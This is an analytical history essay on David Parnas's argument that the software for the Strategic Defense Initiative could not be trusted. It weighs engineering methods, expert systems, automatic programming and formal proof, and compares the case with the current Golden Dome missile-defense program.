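Another member of the panel, Charles Seitz of the California Institute of Technology, was undecided when Parnas resigned. "I'm not convinced that it's either feasible or infeasible," he told the Los Angeles Times. He then did much of the work of assembling the Eastport report. Seitz and Parnas both later served on the advisory panel for the congressional study, although the Office of Technology Assessment took sole responsibility for its conclusions.

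The office concluded that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first time the defense was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of the expected performance, a threshold it acknowledged was arbitrary. By "significant" it meant large enough to take seriously, and it gave no number. The Heritage Foundation was therefore right to complain that newspapers had misread the finding as a prediction that SDI would fail.

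Other experts were more confident than the office. Frederick Brooks, who had written a well-known book on managing large software projects, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why engineers could not build SDI's software with existing technology. That left open Parnas's main question, which was how anyone would know that the software worked.

### How good the defense had to be

The two sides also judged the software by different standards. Parnas took his from Reagan's speech. He reasoned that the country could make nuclear weapons obsolete only if it had extremely high confidence that the software would work when needed.

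The Eastport Study Group did not expect the first deployments to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they stopped enough warheads to make Soviet planners less sure of what an attack would achieve. McCarthy likewise noted that a defense did not have to be perfect to deter an attack. By 1988 SDIO maintained that neither it nor Reagan had ever aimed for a leakproof shield. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the first system SDIO was considering might destroy anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them.

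The example of the ten battle groups shows how much the standard matters. With the shared fault, the defense works in nine wars out of ten. A Soviet planner who did not know about the fault would have to expect the defense to work and might be deterred, but an American president who relied on it and gave up nuclear retaliation would be accepting a one-in-ten chance of having no protection.

Parnas's argument is therefore much stronger against the promise of 1983 than against the modest system SDIO later described. In 1987 he told the Office of Technology Assessment that the defense would have failed catastrophically if the United States had relied on it and then discovered a major flaw that left the country defenseless. A government that relied on it very little would be in less danger, but it would have to keep its nuclear weapons, and Parnas had predicted in his second essay that they would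 "remain a potent threat".

The lower standard did not entirely remove the problem of trust. The Eastport Study Group hoped that by 2000 to 2010 a better defense would mean the United States no longer had to rely solely on the threat of retaliation. As the country came to depend more on the defense, it would need something closer to the confidence Parnas thought unattainable.

### Research money and professional responsibility

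Several people told Parnas that they knew the software was impossible but wanted SDI to continue because it might fund good research. He replied in the eighth essay that taxpayers were supporting the program because it offered them hope, and he asked whether it was honest to take their money on those terms. He said that he was no expert on moral questions and left this one open.

Parnas's practical objection was that the Pentagon was bad at choosing software research. In his experience, most of the officials making these decisions had neither succeeded as researchers nor built large systems. He had watched the Navy spend millions of dollars on a computer design with no technical merit, and had seen contractors produce long reports that nobody used. He thought SDIO was no better placed to judge because it was too busy promoting its program. Nobody on its computing panel had built battle-management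 software, and every member stood to profit if the program continued. If SDIO was funding good research, he wanted teams of scientists and engineers to manage it within a broader program.

The essay rests on Parnas's own experience and gives no figures, but the panel he criticized confirmed part of his account. The Eastport Study Group wrote that many of the Pentagon's largest software contractors were "literally decades behind the state of the art". In the same report, the panel told SDIO that its contractors' designs would not work, which weakens Parnas's charge of self-interest. The Office of Technology Assessment found that technical experts broadly agreed that significant parts of SDI's research were in the national interest, but they disagreed about whether that research belonged in a program aimed at an early decision to deploy.

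Parnas took a firmer moral position in a later essay, "SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility". He had already expressed this idea in his resignation letter, where he told Offutt that scientists and engineers had a duty to answer Reagan's request by saying they had "no technological magic" that would accomplish it. He expected others to disagree, and wrote that many researchers saw SDI as a "pot of gold" and an exciting puzzle.

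According to Parnas, anyone who believes a project cannot achieve its purpose has a duty to tell the people paying for it. This duty applied most clearly to those who privately agreed with him but still took SDIO's money. Seitz could stay on the panel without violating it because he thought in July 1985 that the question was still open.

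## Whether artificial intelligence, automatic programming or proof could solve the problem

Parnas devoted four of his eight essays to methods that might have made SDI's software trustworthy: better engineering, artificial intelligence, automatic programming and mathematical proof. He wrote the essays for SDIO, but the one on artificial intelligence also bears on Strategic Computing, because DARPA was counting on the kind of program he distrusted most. The Eastport Study Group thought adequate software was feasible, but it warned SDIO against hoping for a "magic bullet" and thought that artificial intelligence, automatic programming and proof would not be "sufficient in themselves".

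### Better engineering methods

Parnas had already tried the best methods he knew on a real military program. In 1977 managers at two Navy laboratories worried that programmers were ignoring academic research on software. They asked him to build a second version of a Navy real-time program so that people could compare the two. The project, called Software Cost Reduction, was supposed to take two to four years but was still going in 1985.

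The team worked by six rules. Before designing anything, it wrote a complete statement of what the program had to do. It then divided the program into modules, each hiding a design decision from the rest, so that changing the decision later would affect only one module. It specified each module precisely and used mathematical notation in the documentation. The last two rules required the code to run as cooperating processes with fixed deadlines and to be written in a disciplined style. By 1985 the team had shown that people could apply the first four rules to military software. It had not yet shown that the resulting code would be reliable as well as fast and compact enough.

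Parnas concluded that these methods reduced errors and the need for testing but eliminated neither. They also depended on experience with similar systems. People often cannot decide what a new kind of system should do until they have used one, and designers facing a new problem overlook decisions that ought to shape the modules. His own team had unexpected trouble with a module meant to hide the mathematical model of the Earth's shape, because nobody had designed one before. For SDI's battle management, he wrote, no such experience existed. He said he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect 20 years of research to change this.

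The Eastport Study Group agreed that experts can predict whether a design will work only if they have built something quite similar. It therefore advised SDIO to gain that experience by paying for several prototypes, each starting at about 25 person-years of work, and to let contractors start again when a first approach failed. This is a good answer to Parnas, since a team on its third prototype is no longer new to the problem. However, the team's experience would come from simulated attacks, and the panel acknowledged that a system much larger than its prototype may have entirely new problems.

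A later Defense Science Board study blamed management rather than technology for the main problems with military software, according to a trade magazine's account that Neff (1987) relayed in *Task Force Report on DOD software research*. The study also found that SDI had "a monumental software problem" and no evident program to address it. Frederick Brooks led the study, according to *dsb report*, an online edition of its text. Brooks had also told senators that engineers could build SDI's software with existing technology. The two judgments are compatible because a technically possible task can still be beyond the organization in charge of it.

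### Artificial intelligence

Parnas distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence". AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously required human intelligence. What counts as AI-1 changes over time, because people stop thinking that a problem requires intelligence once they understand the program that solves it. Arithmetic would have counted in the Middle Ages. AI-2 is a particular technique, the rule-based programming used in expert systems. A speech recognizer based on probability theory is AI-1 but not AI-2.

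Parnas had seen outstanding work in AI-1, but each success came from studying one problem carefully, with methods common to the rest of science and engineering. He found no general technique in it that SDIO could use. He considered AI-2 "dangerous" because the rules people give turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Whenever the program fails on a case, its programmers add another rule, until nobody understands the whole program well enough to predict when it will fail next.

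DARPA's plan for Strategic Computing relied heavily on AI-2. DARPA called advances in expert systems perhaps "the most stunning" in the field and wrote that such systems already analyzed situations as well as capable people did. It praised them as adaptable and open to inspection, unlike conventional "black boxes". The carrier battle management system was supposed to modify its own rules after each phase of an engagement.

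DARPA and Parnas were both describing how easily rules can be added to a program, which makes it adaptable but also hard to predict. Which effect matters more depends on how often people can watch the program fail and correct it. Parnas complained that enthusiasts always cited the same expert system in real use, one that chose configurations for VAX computers, and he had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain. The Navy's FRESH, installed a year after he wrote, is a better example, but its users could check it daily. The first serious error in a missile defense might come during the only battle in which it was ever used, when people would have no time to read an explanation of the program's reasoning.

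An expert system's rules come from a human expert, and Parnas also doubted that anyone could look at objects coasting through space and reliably distinguish warheads from decoys. John Cushman, a retired Army general, had described a similar problem in conventional warfare in an appendix to the Defense Science Board's 1984 report. He wrote that modern combined warfare had "no real experts" because nobody had experience of it. He proposed to create some by having officers fight realistic simulated wars, after which programmers could turn their knowledge into rules. If this method were used for missile defense, the officers would learn to recognize only the decoys that the simulator's designers had thought of, and the rules would repeat the designers' mistakes.

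The 1984 panel endorsed DARPA's plan, but its chairman, Joshua Lederberg, reported that the members had not reconciled their views on how soon the technology would be useful. He also reported concern that the forecasts might improperly influence what the Pentagon bought over the next decade. The members included Brooks and Robert Everett, the president of the MITRE Corporation, which engineered defense systems. In an appendix on electronic warfare, Everett and James Croke considered artificial intelligence "promising, even necessary" for planning such operations, but not sufficient. The planners would also need good sensors, great computing power, reliable communications and, above all, a better understanding of how to deal with such complex problems.

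The main text of the Defense Science Board's report was also more cautious than DARPA's plan. It warned that computer scientists could so far solve only "primitive toy problems" in vision, speech and the interpretation of a changing battle. It contrasted a typical laboratory demonstration, which had 100 rules and a day to respond, with a life-or-death application, which might need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. Until recently each rule had cost about $1,000 to produce. At that price the 20,000 rules of DARPA's carrier system would have cost $20 million, more than three times the first year's budget for all of Strategic Computing's applications.

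Much of today's artificial intelligence avoids this expense because it learns from many examples instead of following rules collected in interviews. This weakens Parnas's point about the missing expert, since a program might learn to detect differences between warheads and decoys that no person can see. But it would need realistic examples, and an enemy has good reason to hide its best decoys until a war. His complaint about unpredictability still applies, because engineers cannot tell when a learned program will fail just by reading it, so they depend heavily on testing.

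### Automatic programming

Parnas wrote that people had told him throughout his career that computers would soon write programs themselves, given only a specification, a statement of what the program must do. He traced the idea to a 1940s paper by Saul Gorn, in which "automatic programming" meant that a programmer typed a short code and the computer punched the right holes in a paper tape. People later used the phrase for languages such as FORTRAN. Each advance spared programmers some detail, but they still had to work out the steps the computer would follow.

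Parnas argued that if a specification lists the steps for solving a problem, writing it is programming in another language. If it states only the desired result, the computer has to find the steps, and he expected the resulting programs to be "woefully inefficient". He did not think they would be practical on a system with limited computing capacity and strict deadlines. People also make mistakes in specifications, just as they do in programs.

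The Defense Science Board's panel had been more hopeful. It thought expert systems could simplify programming and debugging, and translate finished code back into a readable specification so that supervisors could detect unauthorized changes. It suggested that software work might be the most important use of expert systems.

AI systems now write much working software from requests in ordinary language, which often describe the desired result without specifying the steps. Parnas's general skepticism about automatic programming has therefore not held up, although he was writing about real-time systems, where the demands are stricter. The labor of writing 10 million lines of code is no longer a strong reason to think a missile defense is impossible.

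Parnas's second objection was that nobody had the information to write a specification for SDI that people could trust. Suppose the specification tells the software to ignore any object that cools quickly in space, because empty balloons cool faster than heavy warheads. An enemy could then hide a warhead inside an insulated balloon that cools on the surface as fast as an empty one. Even a perfect programmer, human or artificial, would produce software that followed the specification and let the warhead through.

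AI could also help with the specification by proposing many more enemy tricks than a human team would think of. Engineers could then revise the specification to deal with them. This would make a surprise less likely, but nobody could show that the list was complete. AI might even rewrite the software during an attack, after the first decoys had revealed the enemy's method. Parnas assumed that nobody could repair the software during so short a war, and fast automatic programming makes that assumption less secure. But the defense would then rely on code that had never been tried in battle and was based on a few minutes of observations, which the enemy might have arranged to mislead it.

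### Mathematical proof

Testing shows how a program behaves on the inputs tried, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets its specification on every input the proof covers. Parnas accepted that this was possible for certain small programs. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that performed easily defined mathematical tasks. At 10 million lines, SDI's software would be at least 20,000 times as long.

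Parnas did not think people should trust a much longer proof even if someone produced one. Mathematicians sometimes publish proofs with errors, and a long, complicated proof that only its author has read is especially unreliable. The most practical proof techniques also applied only to programs that do one thing at a time, whereas a missile defense would have many computers acting at once. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after its hardware failed, and it relied on "extremely unrealistic assumptions".

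The Eastport Study Group recommended proof for a few critical modules, such as those controlling the release of weapons or protecting communications. It thought making these modules simple from the start would matter more than proving them correct. For the rest of the software, it preferred techniques that would limit the damage from errors. A program could check its own results as it ran, for instance by rejecting an attempt to add meters to grams. It could also report how uncertain its results were. A count of 600 missiles, give or take 400, would suggest that the sensors' readings conflicted, while a count of 600, give or take four, could justify activating the defense.

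Proof has since become practical for larger programs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI systems can now do much of this work by writing proofs that a computer checks. Verifying 10 million lines would still be a far larger task, but Parnas's premises about size and labor are much weaker than in 1985. His worry about unread proofs is also much less serious now, because a computer can check every step of a proof that no person has read.

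Many of the properties people prove about software are much easier to state than the purpose of a missile defense. One is that a program will never crash with a memory error. An engineer can write that requirement without knowing anything about an enemy, because almost every program should satisfy it.

The builders of a missile defense could use such proofs to show, for example, that the software never fires a weapon without authorization. They could not prove that it will recognize every warhead, because they cannot describe in advance everything an enemy might launch. If they specified the cooling rule, a proof would guarantee only that the software always followed it, even when the balloon contained a warhead.

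A proof also depends on assumptions about damage. Engineers can prove that a network keeps working after losing any two of its ten computers, for example, but an attacker may destroy three. Parnas wrote that he did not know what a proof of SDI's software would mean if he had one. It would mean that the programmers had correctly implemented their assumptions about the attack, but only a realistic test could show with much confidence whether those assumptions were right.

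### Golden Dome

The United States is again building a large missile defense, called Golden Dome. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) traces its planned data centers in orbit to SDI's Brilliant Pebbles interceptors. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that military leaders expect artificial intelligence to have an important role in command and control. In 1984, Perry and Adams thought a missile defense could perform its main tasks without artificial intelligence.

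DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that Golden Dome's first large-scale tests concentrated on software and on command and control. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said their purpose was to validate the software and new links between sensors and weapons. Testing software this early is closer to the Eastport Study Group's advice than to the designs of SDI's first contractors. Such tests can show whether the parts work together, but not how the software would handle decoys the testers have never seen.

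The program's first goals are also much narrower than Reagan's. The first phase is meant to deter a strike aimed at killing American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue nation, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* and Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A small attack would be easier to simulate in a test than the 30,000 warheads that Fletcher's team considered in 1983, and engineers could estimate the computers' peak load with more confidence. But a strike on the leadership might come from a country that can build much better decoys than a rogue nation can.
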